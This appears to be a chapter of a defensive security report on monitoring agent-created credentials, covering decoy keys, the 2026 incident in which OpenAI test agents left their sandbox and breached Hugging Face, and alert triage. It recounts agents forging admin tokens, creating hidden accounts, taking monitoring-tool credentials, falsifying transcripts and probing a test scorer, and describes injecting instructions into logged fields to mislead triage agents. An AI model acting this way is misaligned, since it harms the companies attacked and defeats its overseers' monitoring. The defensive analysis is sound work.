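The last column comes from comparing the inventory with the log:

```
Live    = keys that IAM lists today
Logged  = keys in CreateAccessKey records,
          minus keys in DeleteAccessKey records

Live but not Logged:   find out why the creation record is missing
Logged but not Live:   find out why the deletion record is missing
In both:               look for an owner and an approved ticket
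```

Report-user's key is active, but the trail has no record of its creation. IAM lists the creation date as 3 June 2026, when the trail should have been running and should have recorded it.

The team first checks whether other identity events from that day are missing. If the trail's files contain no IAM events, the trail probably covers only a single Region outside Virginia. If the gap covers only a few hours, the digest files can help show whether someone deleted log files or turned the trail off.

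Suppose an agent had stopped the trail for two hours that morning. Finance might be able to confirm that it asked for report-user's key, in which case the key would be harmless. But the team would now know that its log has a gap, and would have to check every user, role and policy that could have changed during it. No alert would have prompted this check, because the events that should have triggered one would never have reached the log files.

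An inventory entry can also reveal a fault in a detection rule, if the log records the credential's creation but the security team received no alert. Elastic's rule, for example, exempts Terraform, so it would not have raised an alert for a key that an agent created through Terraform.

The team must compare its inventory with the provider's log before the log's records expire. A team that relies only on AWS's event history has 90 days, and one on Entra's free tier has seven. Even then, the comparison misses a key that an agent creates and deletes between two inventories if the log recorded neither event.

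The owner and purpose columns take the most work to maintain. According to Help Net Security's *Machine identities outnumber humans 109 to 1*, most companies in a recent survey could explain what their AI agents were for, but far fewer could say what the agents could access or when their permissions would end. Knowing only an agent's purpose wouldn't help an analyst judge whether it should be using build-user's key.

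### Why published ratios differ

Vendors often illustrate the size of this task with the ratio of machine identities to people. Palo Alto Networks' *2026 Identity Security Landscape* (2026), a survey of more than 2,900 security decision-makers, gives 109 to 1. The previous edition, CyberArk's *Machine Identities Outnumber Humans by More Than 80 to 1* (2025), gave the lower figure in its title. AlgeriaTech's *The Credential Explosion No One Planned For* cites 144 to 1 from Entro Security, and a blog post titled *machine identities outnumber humans* puts the lowest published figure at 45 to 1.

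That post attributes the spread to the lack of an agreed definition, which seems right. A service account with three keys is one identity if a survey counts only accounts, and four if it also counts keys. AlgeriaTech lists API keys, OAuth tokens and certificates among the "identities" in CyberArk's figure. On that basis, an agent that replaces its token every hour could add one entry or thousands, depending on whether each new token is counted. The ratio varies by country even within the 2026 survey, and ITWeb reports 92 to 1 for South Africa.

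The surveys also rely on people's estimates of how many software identities their companies have, though many companies have never listed them, and the publishers sell products for managing these identities. It is still safe to conclude that software identities greatly outnumber staff. But a company can't use the ratio to tell whether its own inventory is complete, and would learn more by counting the entries that have no owner.

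### Decoy credentials

Scanning and inventories reduce the number of old keys but can't show that an agent has just found one. A decoy credential can. This is a real key, also called a honeytoken or canary, that belongs to an identity with no permissions and no job. The team puts it where somebody searching for credentials would look, and raises an alert if a request ever uses it:

```
DECOYS = { "AKIAEXAMPLE9" }

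for each CloudTrail record R:
    if R.userIdentity.accessKeyId is in DECOYS:
        raise alert with R
```

Unlike build-user's key, the decoy has no legitimate use, so every request made with it is suspect. *PHANTOM* (2026) points out that the decoy also works after an unnoticed theft, because the thief triggers an alert by trying the key anywhere.

Like other log evidence, the alert doesn't show the motive. The most likely cause of a false alarm is a secret scanner that finds the decoy and tests whether it works, so the team should give its own scanner a list of decoys to skip.

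The alert also depends on what the log records. If the agent uses the decoy only to try to open a stored file, the default log won't include the refusal. Reading the decoy without using it creates no alert.

The chance that a decoy key catches an agent depends on which other keys the agent can find. If a folder contains one working key and three decoys, and the agent tries them in random order until one works, it will try a decoy first three times out of four. Real agents don't choose at random and would probably prefer a key whose name fits the task, so a decoy called `release-deploy` is more likely to attract a deployment agent than one called `test`.

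*PHANTOM* argues that attackers can recognize decoys made from a template because such decoys lack the names and habits of the organization around them. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) cites a test in which an attacking agent correctly identified fake servers 97% of the time when its prompt listed the telltale signs, and 19% of the time without the list. The test used whole servers, which offer more clues than a single key.

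*Optional Traps* (2026) notes that few studies compare decoys against equally well-protected systems without them. Its experiment makes that comparison with AI agents and a canary credential. When a client uses the decoy, an alert triggers an automatic block on that client, and the experiment measures whether this disrupts a legitimate client on the same system. This check matters because a coding assistant and its developer may share the credentials that such a block would revoke.

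In *Agentic Cloud Decoys*, Manivannan and Alharthi (2026) tested an automated way to investigate access to a decoy. The decoy, an AWS storage bucket with a name that suggested financial records, contained fake files such as `api_keys.txt`. CloudTrail recorded each access, and a program grouped the events by network address, access key, principal and bucket. A language-model agent then looked up the identity and related activity and wrote a report for an analyst.

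The researchers tested the agent on ten scripted scenarios, including listing the files, reading several of them, deleting one and being refused access. The agent reconstructed nine completely. In the tenth, the script waited twenty minutes between listing the files and reading them. The agent failed to connect the two halves because the program started a new session after fifteen minutes without activity. The researchers found no claim in any report without a source in the evidence.

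The paper gives a time of four to five minutes from the first event to the finished report. The program it describes can't be that fast, because it waits for fifteen minutes without activity before closing a session. The paper's breakdown of the time allows only three minutes for that wait. The table of settings has placeholders where the names of the language models should be, so nobody could repeat the test exactly.

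The study had no comparison system, and Manivannan and Alharthi scored the reports themselves, as they acknowledge. The study suggests that an agent can compile a useful account of simple decoy access. It provides no evidence on whether an intruding AI agent would access the decoy bucket, because the intruders were simulated by scripts that always did.

The design also gives intruders a new way to plant instructions for the investigating agent. Whoever makes a request chooses the file names and user-agent string that CloudTrail records, and the agent then reads them. An intruder could request a file whose name contains an instruction to ignore the rest of the session. Manivannan and Alharthi specify a defence that shortens such text and marks it as data, but their prototype doesn't include it. Until it does, a person should check the original records before acting on the agent's report.

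## What the incidents of 2026 show about credential monitoring

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, used AI agents to investigate an intrusion in July 2026. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the agents analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, a job that would usually take days. The intruders turned out to be AI agents from a test that OpenAI was running.

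OpenAI, Hugging Face and outside investigators have published accounts of the incident. Readers can use these accounts to examine which credentials the agents found and which they created, what the logs contained, what raised an alert and who acted. The same questions apply to the year's smaller cases, one of which had a human attacker.

### A test that left its sandbox

According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. They ran without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, in a sandbox meant to keep them off the internet. They could install software through Artifactory, JFrog's package store, which OpenAI hosted itself.

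The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved in OpenAI's evaluations. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for other ways to pass and began leaving each other messages in Artifactory. Later they used Artifactory to reach the internet. An unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent carried out most of the intrusion, but GPT-5.6 Sol, a released model, also took part.

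*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the main message board in July and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. OpenAI gave them more than a thousand transcripts and could redact their report. They did not examine how OpenAI handled its alerts, so that part of the account comes from OpenAI.

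### The alert of 27 June

OpenAI had given many test agents the same Artifactory credential for downloading packages. On 26 June, agents used this credential and a flaw in how Artifactory renewed tokens to obtain an administrator token. Within 22 minutes, they had created two permanent accounts with administrator rights.

The next day, a monitoring tool flagged a scan of OpenAI's internal research network. Responders traced the scan to an ExploitGym run and saw that agents were exchanging messages through Artifactory and using it to reach other systems. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run, and it continued.

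The alert was about network traffic, and OpenAI's report mentions no alert about the new accounts. An administrator account that no employee created is harder to explain away than scanning by agents that are taking a hacking test, so an alert about the accounts might have led to a different decision. But it might have made no difference, since the responders already knew that the agents were misusing Artifactory.

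The agents kept their administrator access until 4 July and used it to install add-ons that ran their commands. Their activity then overloaded Artifactory, which became unavailable late that day. OpenAI's responders found an unauthorized permanent account on 5 July, almost nine days after the agents had created it. The responders might have found it much later if Artifactory had kept working.

The main text of OpenAI's report mentions one account, but the table of events names two, created nine minutes apart. The difference matters in a clean-up, because deleting only one would have left the other. OpenAI instead took the whole installation offline and replaced it, which probably removed both.

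The table gives the minute each account was created, so some record of their creation must have survived. But the accounts were in Artifactory, not in a cloud provider's identity system. A rule that searches CloudTrail for CreateUser would have missed them, as would an inventory of IAM users. To catch accounts like these, a company has to collect the logs and user lists of every shared service its agents can reach, including package stores, which are easy to overlook.

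### Why replacing Artifactory wasn't enough

OpenAI removed the shared credential from new test runs and blocked the flaw the agents had used. It resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. Responders had noticed the message board on 27 June, but at that point the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know about it or understand its significance.

By 8 July, agents had reached the internet again. The next day, Artifactory issued access tokens valid for a year to unauthenticated callers. Later attempts to obtain administrator rights failed, but the tokens were set to outlast the test by months. A daily check for tokens with unusually long lifetimes could have found them, even without a rule for the request that created them.

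On 13 July, agents stole the key Artifactory uses to sign its tokens and forged an administrator token with it. Copies of the key material stayed in a part of Artifactory that any agent could read. Six days later, agents running a different unreleased model in a separate test found the material and forged a new administrator token. They didn't need the first agents' accounts, so deleting those accounts would not have kept them out.

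A forged token leaves no creation record, because the service never issued it. It can still be detected if the service gives each token an identifier and logs every token it issues. A valid token whose identifier isn't in that log must be a forgery, unless the log has a gap. Replacing the key is also necessary. Delinea's *Every credential was a read* (2026), which examines a similar theft at Hugging Face, goes further and argues that this is the only remedy, because detection has nothing to work with when there is no creation record.

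### Credentials that were already public

The agents got their first Hugging Face credentials from public sources, without breaking into anything. In May, during an unrelated training run, agents found six user tokens that people had exposed on the internet and used them to create a repository on Hugging Face. On 10 July, an agent found 14 more in a public dataset. It confirmed that they gave write access and posted them on the message board, where any other agent could get them.

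Agents also found a login for a user of another storage service in an archive of public text snippets. From 9 to 13 July they used that user's account to store files and more credentials. OpenAI calls this service "Organization 1" and found no evidence that the service's systems were otherwise affected.

All of these credentials already existed, so only Hugging Face, the storage service or the account owners could have noticed their unusual use. OpenAI might have seen the agents' outgoing traffic, but it didn't hold the login records.

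One system the agents used, a customer's application on the cloud computing service Modal, had no credential to monitor because it accepted requests without authentication. The agents took control of the application and worked from there for most of the campaign. Modal told OpenAI that the Modal platform itself was not compromised.

### The shared credential at Hugging Face

Hugging Face processes user-uploaded datasets on clusters, which are groups of machines managed by Kubernetes. On 11 July, agents uploaded datasets that exposed the processing system's secrets and later made it run the agents' commands. From there, the agents gained control of a machine and read the cluster's stored credentials.

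One stored object held 136 keys, two of which were especially useful to the agents. The first let them add their own devices to Hugging Face's private network. The second belonged to a broker, a program that connects staff and tools to the company's clusters. Hugging Face had given the broker a single credential for all the clusters and had put it in the Kubernetes group with full administrator rights. The agents used that credential to become administrators of two clusters within one second and to reach most of the others that accepted it.

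The agents did not have to widen the broker's permissions because Hugging Face had already granted it the ones they needed. A rule that compares permissions before and after a change would therefore have found nothing. An ongoing search for paths to an administrator could have found the problem months earlier if it had treated the stored credential as a link in those paths.

Sharing the credential also made the logs less useful. Delinea points out that when every cluster uses the same credential, the logs can't show which cluster sent a request. OpenAI had similarly used one Artifactory login for many test agents.

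A narrower credential limited the damage elsewhere. An agent running GPT-5.6 obtained temporary credentials for one of Hugging Face's worker machines and could read information about that machine and its programs. When the agent tried to list the rest of the cluster and read its secrets, the cluster denied the requests. Such denials are also useful to a monitoring team because a worker machine has little need to read every secret in the cluster.

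### Counting reads and new credentials

Delinea, which sells software for controlling privileged access, divides the Hugging Face intrusion into twelve steps. It describes ten as reads of existing secrets and two as the creation of new tokens. Its own labels give a different count:

| Delinea's label | Steps |
|---|---|
| Read | 4 |
| Access gained with a credential | 4 |
| New token ("mint") | 2 |
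| Code execution | 1 |
| Entry, by uploading a file | 1 |

Ten steps didn't create a token, but not all of them read a secret. They include running code and uploading a file, and the four "access" steps mostly used credentials that the agents had read earlier.

The count of two new credentials is also too low. Delinea reports that the agents enrolled devices in the private network 181 times, and each enrolment gave a device an identity that the network accepted. It also says the agents signed their own identity tokens with a stolen key. Delinea doesn't count either as a "mint" in its chain, but a monitoring team should count both, because each can leave access in place after someone replaces the original secret.

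The published accounts differ on how the forged tokens were used. Delinea says they were seen being used only to read the agents' own private datasets. OpenAI's later report says an agent used a token forged with Hugging Face's signing material to download a 731 MB private file from a user's account. The two accounts may concern different keys, but the later one describes more serious access.

The times of the early steps are also uncertain, so their exact order is less clear than a numbered chain suggests. Delinea places an agent's command to read a worker's token at 10:10 on 11 July, but OpenAI puts the first confirmed command on a Hugging Face worker at 16:07.

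Delinea's main point is better supported than its arithmetic. Hugging Face drew a similar conclusion in its own timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). The company lists long-lived credentials and overly broad access among the familiar weaknesses that a capable human could also have exploited, according to passages reposted by skybrian in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. The most valuable secrets existed before the agents arrived, so alerts for new credentials would have been more likely to catch the intrusion's consequences than its beginning.

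### What Hugging Face's logs held

Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions from 9 to 13 July by matching its platform's records with some of the agents' own logs. Its staff had retrieved those logs, while stopping the intrusion, from the outside system the agents were working from. Without the agents' logs, it would probably have been much harder to tell which requests belonged together.

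The company could partly determine the extent of the damage from its own records. Agents had used a password that never expired to read a database. According to Delinea, the database's audit log showed no changes from the machines involved, and the network logs showed no bulk copying. A company without such logs would have to assume that its data had been changed and copied in bulk.

Delinea adds that every destructive cloud request the agents made was a trial run, in which the provider checks whether the caller has permission but doesn't carry out the action. AWS returns an error code for a trial run even when the caller has permission. A rule for destructive actions that matches only successful requests, as Elastic's rule for new keys does, would therefore miss an agent testing what it could delete.

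The first warning came from a system that uses a language model to separate real signals from daily noise. Hugging Face says that correlating several signals revealed the compromise. But the warning didn't reach a person quickly. Based on Hugging Face's timeline, Delinea reports that the system connected the events correctly but then failed to escalate them.

There had been earlier signs. Kaspersky's *Lessons from the Hugging Face breach caused by OpenAI agents* says Hugging Face's defences blocked numerous attempts over several days without anybody reacting. Kaspersky sells security products, and the importance of a blocked attempt is easier to see in hindsight. Hugging Face's timeline offers a plausible reason for the delay: thousands of failed attempts hid the one path that worked.

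The company's staff then closed the weaknesses, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the exposed credentials. The agents had moved through the company's clusters over a weekend, so staff also changed the alerting to reach a responder within minutes of a serious signal on any day.

### How OpenAI found out

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. The next day, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected.

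On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool raised another alert, this time for unusual identity-related requests by roles associated with Artifactory. It was the only one of the three OpenAI alerts in the company's report to be triggered by identity activity. The alert led responders to the agents, but nearly six days after the last action Hugging Face had recorded. It was triggered by what the agents were then doing inside OpenAI, and OpenAI treats that activity as separate from the chain of events that led to Hugging Face.

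The agents kept going after the alert:

| Time on 19 July (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03 | The monitoring tool raises the alert |
| 14:43 | Agents use stolen credentials to read 956 secrets |
| 16:48 | An agent creates an Artifactory administrator account |
| 17:37 | Responders begin stopping the ExploitGym runs |
| 00:55 the next day | Responders delete the account |

More than five and a half hours passed between the alert and the start of the shutdown, and the new account existed for about eight hours. The 956 secrets included credentials for the monitoring tool. OpenAI doesn't report that the agents used these credentials to interfere with the tool, but an agent holding them might be able to suppress later alerts. A monitoring tool's credentials should therefore be stored where the systems it monitors can't read them.

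In the first hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created. OpenAI doesn't give creation dates for most of them. At least one was created after the alert, so a team that lists unauthorized accounts when an alert arrives has to list them again after stopping the agents.

OpenAI also found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files that day and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own investigation. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this exchange as the moment when OpenAI realized that the two companies were investigating the same incident. A record of exactly which credentials an intruder took helps a company replace them, and it also lets two companies recognize the same intruder even when their logs have nothing else in common.

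OpenAI says the system it now uses to monitor models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It made that estimate after it knew what to look for. An earlier warning would also have helped only if someone had stopped the run, and the staff who investigated the 27 June alert had decided not to stop it.

### What the agents' own records can prove

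Wijk and colleagues evaluated transcripts and found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of them, always on a small scale, for example by showing a different command from the one that ran. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors use. Both statements may be true, since an intact log can still contain a misleading command. An investigator should therefore treat a transcript as a lead and check any important act, such as the creation of a key, against a record the agent can't write to.

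The same caution applies to the logs Hugging Face retrieved from the agents' outside system, which they fully controlled. Hugging Face doesn't report any falsification, but it was right to match those logs against its own platform records, because a false entry would have had no counterpart in them.

Provider records have the opposite weakness, since they can't show why an agent acted. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes Hugging Face's view that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' reasoning, concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. Many already had a way to produce the correct answer and were looking for a way that the scorer would accept as honest.

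The right response would have depended on what the agents were looking for. Removing the solution files might have stopped a search for solutions, but agents trying to learn how the scorer worked would still have had reason to keep searching.

### Gemini and Claude in tests

Tests of Google's Gemini also led to three intrusions, and in two of them the model used credentials it had found in public code. Like the Hugging Face tokens, these credentials were old and belonged to someone else. The owner could have detected their use by an unfamiliar system, while the company running the test would have needed to monitor the model's outgoing requests.

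Anthropic had a similar problem. Delinea notes that three Claude models gained access to three organizations' production systems during misconfigured tests, using methods as basic as exploiting weak passwords. An agent that guesses a password creates no credential either. It may leave failed sign-ins, but if its first guess is right, the log contains only an otherwise ordinary successful login from an unusual place.

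These cases make it less likely that only OpenAI's models use credentials they find. Such use often succeeds because exposed secrets tend to keep working for years, as GitGuardian's retests showed.

### A human attacker with AI help

In early 2026, the cloud security company Sysdig reported an AWS intrusion in which a human attacker used language models to work faster, created administrator keys and took control of the account in under ten minutes. The intrusion is evidence about how much time defenders have, but it provides little evidence about what an agent does on its own when it gets stuck.

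A rule for CreateAccessKey is designed to detect new administrator keys, but the alert could easily have come too late. With CloudTrail's average delivery time and a search every five minutes, the alert appears roughly five to ten minutes after the attacker creates the key, and an analyst still has to read it. An EventBridge alarm would be faster, and a ban on creating keys would have blocked the request.

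The response also differs. OpenAI could end its agents' activity by shutting down the test and the model. A company can't shut down a human attacker, so after it revokes the keys, it has to assume that the attacker will try again, perhaps with another credential taken during the same ten minutes.

### Which steps an alert could have caught

The table shows where an alert was possible if the company collected the right log and had a rule for each kind of event. It does not show where alerts occurred.

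| Step | Creation | Widening | Unusual use | Where the evidence would be |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents use Hugging Face tokens found in public | No | No | Yes | Hugging Face's access logs |
| Agents turn a shared login into an administrator token | Yes | Yes | No | Artifactory |
| Agents create administrator accounts | Yes | No | No | Artifactory |
| Agents obtain one-year tokens | Yes | No | No | Artifactory |
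| Agents read stored secrets, including 136 keys in one object | No | No | Yes | Kubernetes audit log |
| Agents issue themselves tokens for a stronger service account | Yes | Yes | No | Kubernetes audit log |
| Agents enrol devices in the private network | Yes | No | No | The network's device list |
| Agents use the broker's shared credential | No | No | Yes | Broker and cluster logs |
| Agents forge tokens with a stolen signing key | No | No | Only by comparison with issued tokens | The service that accepts the tokens |
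| Gemini uses credentials found in public code | No | No | Yes | The credential owner's logs |
| Sysdig's attacker creates administrator keys | Yes | Yes, if the caller had fewer permissions | No | CloudTrail |

Six of the eleven steps created a credential or an identity, but only the last of these would appear in CloudTrail as a new access key. The other five took place inside Artifactory, Kubernetes or a private network. A company could follow all of AWS's advice on monitoring IAM and still miss them.

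Elastic says its existing rules cover the kinds of behaviour seen at each stage of the Hugging Face intrusion. That may well be true, but it is easier to match rules to an attack after the details are published. Even if the rules had triggered alerts, people might not have acted on them. Hugging Face's system connected the events but did not promptly alert a person, and OpenAI's staff looked into the alert of 27 June and let the run continue.

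The cases can't show how often agents misuse credentials. OpenAI was testing hacking ability with safeguards switched off, using a model trained to persist and tasks that may have been impossible. In a later experiment, OpenAI found that its production instructions and tools could reduce the tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. That result is preliminary and comes from the company whose models caused the incident, but it is a good reason not to assume that an office assistant would behave as the model did in the test.

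The selection is also biased towards noisy incidents. OpenAI's agents overloaded a server and sent tens of thousands of messages. An agent that quietly creates one extra key during a software release may never be noticed, let alone appear in a published report. The ratio of found to created credentials in these cases could therefore be quite different from that in ordinary companies. A deployment agent with broad IAM permissions can create a new key with a single request, so it has less need to search for an old one.

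## Alert fatigue, triage and response time

That request would be one of thousands of identity events in the log, nearly all of them harmless. When unauthorized acts are this rare, even an accurate rule produces mostly false alerts, because a small error rate on many harmless events produces more alerts than a high detection rate on a few unauthorized ones.

### Why rare events make poor alerts

Precision, the share of alerts that are about real unauthorized acts, depends on three rates:

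```
precision = (b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

b = base rate: share of all events that are unauthorized
d = detection rate: share of unauthorized events the rule flags
f = false-alarm rate: share of harmless events the rule flags
```

Suppose the web shop's account produces 20,000 identity events a month and 2 of them are unauthorized. A rule flags 90% of unauthorized events and 1% of harmless ones:

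```
real alerts  = 2 × 0.90          = 1.8
false alerts = 19,998 × 0.01     = about 200
precision    = 1.8 / (1.8 + 200) = about 0.9%
```

An analyst would open about 112 alerts for each real one. Perfect detection would raise the precision only to about 1%. Lowering the false-alarm rate helps far more:

| False-alarm rate | False alerts per month | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 200 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 20 | 8% |
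| 0.01% | 2 | 47% |
| 0.009% | 1.8 | 50% |

For half the alerts to be real, the rule can flag only about one harmless event in 11,000.

In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (2000) imagined a small computer installation that produces a million log records a day, including ten from each of two intrusions. Even with perfect detection and a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000, a third of the alarms would be false. Axelsson cited research on power stations and factories suggesting that most operators stop trusting an alarm that is wrong half the time, but noted that nobody had run such experiments in computer security.

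A team can also improve precision by raising the base rate, which means reducing the number of harmless events the rule checks. For example, when tokens replace stored keys, fewer harmless key creations trigger new-key alerts.

### What research on analysts has found

Many companies have a security operations centre, a team that reads alerts and decides which to investigate. For *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 workers at these centres and interviewed 21 from seven centres. Fourteen of the 20 agreed that their tools frequently produced false positives. The 99% in the title is one interviewee's estimate. The researchers attribute most of these false positives to "benign triggers", where the rule matched correctly but the activity had a legitimate business reason.

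When an engineer asks an agent to create a key, the resulting alert is benign. A detection rule can exclude such alerts only by checking whether the key was approved.

Iyer and Wang, with colleagues at the University of Illinois, analysed 115 million network alerts logged at a working centre from 2018 to 2022, a period with 11 known successful attacks. That is about one attack for every ten million alerts, although one attack can cause many alerts.

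*The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) cites measurements from a centre that received 24,000 to 134,000 alerts a day, of which about 0.01% corresponded to true attacks and 49% were benign triggers. A research survey, *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), gives the same 0.01% for a single large centre and connects it to Axelsson's argument. These figures may all describe one organization, so they are weak evidence of what is typical.

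Analysts can also reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) gave 12 analysts at a European security operations centre six cases built from the centre's own alarms. The analysts' verdicts were correct 83% of the time, but only 39% of their explanations identified the actual cause. An analyst who wrongly attributes an agent's harmless key to the rotation job might then create a lasting exemption for the wrong role.

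None of these studies measured identity alerts separately, so the shop would have to count its own identity alerts. At 15 minutes per alert, the 200 false alerts in the example would take 50 hours a month to review.

### How agents change the numbers

Agents add harmless identity changes. If they increase the shop's events tenfold while the number of unauthorized acts stays at two, the same rule produces 2,000 false alerts a month and its precision falls to 0.09%. Reviewing those alerts would take 500 hours, roughly the work of three full-time analysts. If unauthorized acts also increase tenfold, precision stays at 0.9%, but the false alerts still take 500 hours to review.

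A simulation suggests that teams may miss more attacks as volume grows. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) modelled the systems of a large technology company and measured the share of attacks that different methods found while producing no more than ten false alerts a day. When Canale multiplied the number of people and the traffic by ten, the share found by one of the better methods fell from 62% to 32%. The computation needed to process each event hardly changed, so a lack of computing power did not explain the drop.

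Agents also behave less regularly than scheduled programs, so it is harder to define what is unusual for them.

Agents act quickly and can do several things at once. *Threat Actors Uses Agentic AI to Rapidly Compromise Cloud Target* (Muncaster, 2026) describes an AWS intrusion investigated by the security company Sygnia. A lone attacker used AI-assisted workflows to search for secrets, create access keys and users, copy databases and disrupt services at the same time. Sygnia says the attack took 72 hours and would otherwise have taken weeks. An analyst working through alerts one by one could still be checking the first new key while another workflow was copying a database.

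### Exemptions

The usual remedy for a rule that raises too many false alerts is to exempt the activity that triggers them. This can work very well at first. In Canale's simulation, exemptions learned from harmless activity cut false alerts from one set of rules from 4,310 a day to 62, while the share of attacks found fell only from 69% to 60%. But the tuned rules found only 22% of attacks of types Canale added later, compared with 85% of attacks of the types that existed during tuning.

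Exemptions also tend to stay in place. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran examined nine years of changes to the main public collection of Sigma rules. Rule authors added exemptions 1,642 times and removed them 304 times, and an estimated 87% of exemptions were still in force after three years. Exemptions lasted just as long when the rule was the only one in the collection for its type of attack. A company may maintain its own list better than volunteers maintain a shared one, but its staff have a similar incentive to add exemptions that stop noisy alerts and no equally pressing reason to remove them.

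The study also found that an ordinary program could satisfy 64% of the exemptions for file paths by choosing a suitable filename. Elastic's exemption for Terraform has the same weakness. An exemption for identity events should instead name the role, the action and the target, and expire on a set date unless somebody renews it.

### Grouping and scoring alerts

Grouping alerts lets an analyst judge related events together. In the deployment example, the refused read, the policy edit and the new key could produce three alerts. Grouping them by session creates one case that is much more informative than any single alert.

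Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026) tested a related method in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* They scored each alert by its severity, rarity and irregularity, and by the number and variety of other alerts around the same time, usually on the same machine. Across eight datasets, a true alert ranked above a false one 92% of the time on average, compared with 72% when alerts were ranked by severity alone. In one dataset with 44 true alerts and 9,142 false ones, the top tenth of the ranking contained 43 of the true ones, but about 95% of the alerts in that tenth were false.

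The best scores came from also using alerts that arrived after the one being ranked, which means waiting about half an hour. With earlier alerts alone, the average fell from 92% to 75%. The datasets contained host and network alerts, most without a username, so the study provides only indirect evidence about identity logs.

For agents, the temporary key's identifier is the best basis for a group. The group also has to continue when an agent changes credentials, so if deploy-agent starts using build-user's new key, the system should add those requests to the session that created the key. In Canale's results, linking identities this way raised the share of cross-system attacks found from 62% to 81% with the same limit on false alerts. Grouping adds little when an agent creates one key and does nothing else.

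A score can also reflect the permissions an event adds, including any the identity can reach through other roles. This ranks alerts by how much harm the event could do rather than by how likely the alert is to be real. An alert for an approved administrator key still goes to the top of the list, so precision may not improve, but the alerts an overworked team never reaches are the less dangerous ones.

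### Learned baselines

A learned baseline is a model of normal behaviour that is built from past logs and flags departures from it. Axelsson warned in 2000 that an attacker could gradually train such a system to classify misuse as normal. An agent could do the same unintentionally if it was already creating unnecessary keys when the training period began.

In Canale's simulation, simple baselines used alone found 56% of attacks but produced 317 false alerts a day. Within the limit of ten, they found only 7%. They were more useful as one signal among several.

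Madireddy (2025) reports much better results for identity logs in *Graph Neural Network–Based Adaptive Threat Detection*. The system represents users, roles and resources as points in a graph and access events as links between them. A neural network learns to predict these links and flags events that differ too much from its predictions. The system had a precision of 93%, a detection rate of 91% and a false-alarm rate of 4%. The three other learned models compared had precisions between 83% and 88%.

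The test doesn't resemble live operation. The abstract mentions real-world data, but the description of the experiment covers only synthetic logs, with 500 users, 60 roles and 300 resources over 30 days. The results also imply that attacks were very common in the test data:

```
0.93 = (b × 0.91) / (b × 0.91 + (1 − b) × 0.04)
b    = about 0.37
```

About 37% of the test events must therefore have been malicious. In the shop's log, where the share is 2 in 20,000, the same detector would produce about 800 false alerts a month and have a precision of about 0.2%. That is worse than the simple rule in the first example. The system is also meant to improve by retraining on confirmed cases, but two unauthorized acts a month would provide very few.

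Canale tested a different graph network and found that it ranked attacks less accurately than a simple count of each identity's connections, both in the simulation and on real login records. Canale's finding doesn't refute Madireddy's results, but Madireddy didn't test against a measure that simple. A company considering such a detector should run it on a month of its own logs and count the false alerts.

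### Triage by language models

A language model can read an alert, look up related records and recommend whether to close it. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) reports a test in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 sorted 100 alerts, half of them real. It recognized all 50 real alerts and 46 of the 50 false ones. If it did equally well on the shop's 200 false alerts and 1.8 real ones, about 16 false alerts would remain, and precision would rise from 0.9% to about 10%.

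Models can miss many attack alerts in harder tests, where they have to find the evidence themselves. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) replayed four days of logs and had a model investigate 1,247 alerts, 225 of them from an attack. They tried five common ways of organizing the model's work, and with each one it missed at least 40.4% of the attack alerts.

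The model was much more likely to dismiss an attack alert when its searches returned nothing. In CloudTrail, an empty result may mean only that the company hasn't turned on data events. A triage model therefore needs a description of which logs exist and what they leave out.

Tsegai and colleagues then divided the work among several agents. One proposes a verdict, another challenges it, and a third decides. The system requires stronger evidence to close an alert than to escalate it. This version missed 3.1% of attack alerts and sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts. The improvement is large, but only two of the attack alerts involved privilege escalation, and three rules produced 96% of the harmless alerts. Approved and unapproved keys would probably be harder to tell apart.

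Canale found that language models removed about 90% of false alerts from the analysts' queue, but also completely removed 31% to 44% of the attacks that earlier stages had detected. Attackers could make this worse by writing a plausible excuse into a field they controlled, such as a claim that an operations team had authorized the program. With up to eight attempts per attack, such excuses led the smaller of two models to close 56% of the attacks it had previously passed on to analysts. An AI agent that chooses its own session name could put a similar excuse there.

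Limiting the model's authority helped. In Canale's final design, a fixed policy sends the riskiest alerts straight to analysts, and the model can close other alerts only when it reports high confidence. In the first three simulations, the outcome depended on the model's verdict for 25 of the 127 detected attacks, and the model missed none of them. In three more simulations, it missed four.

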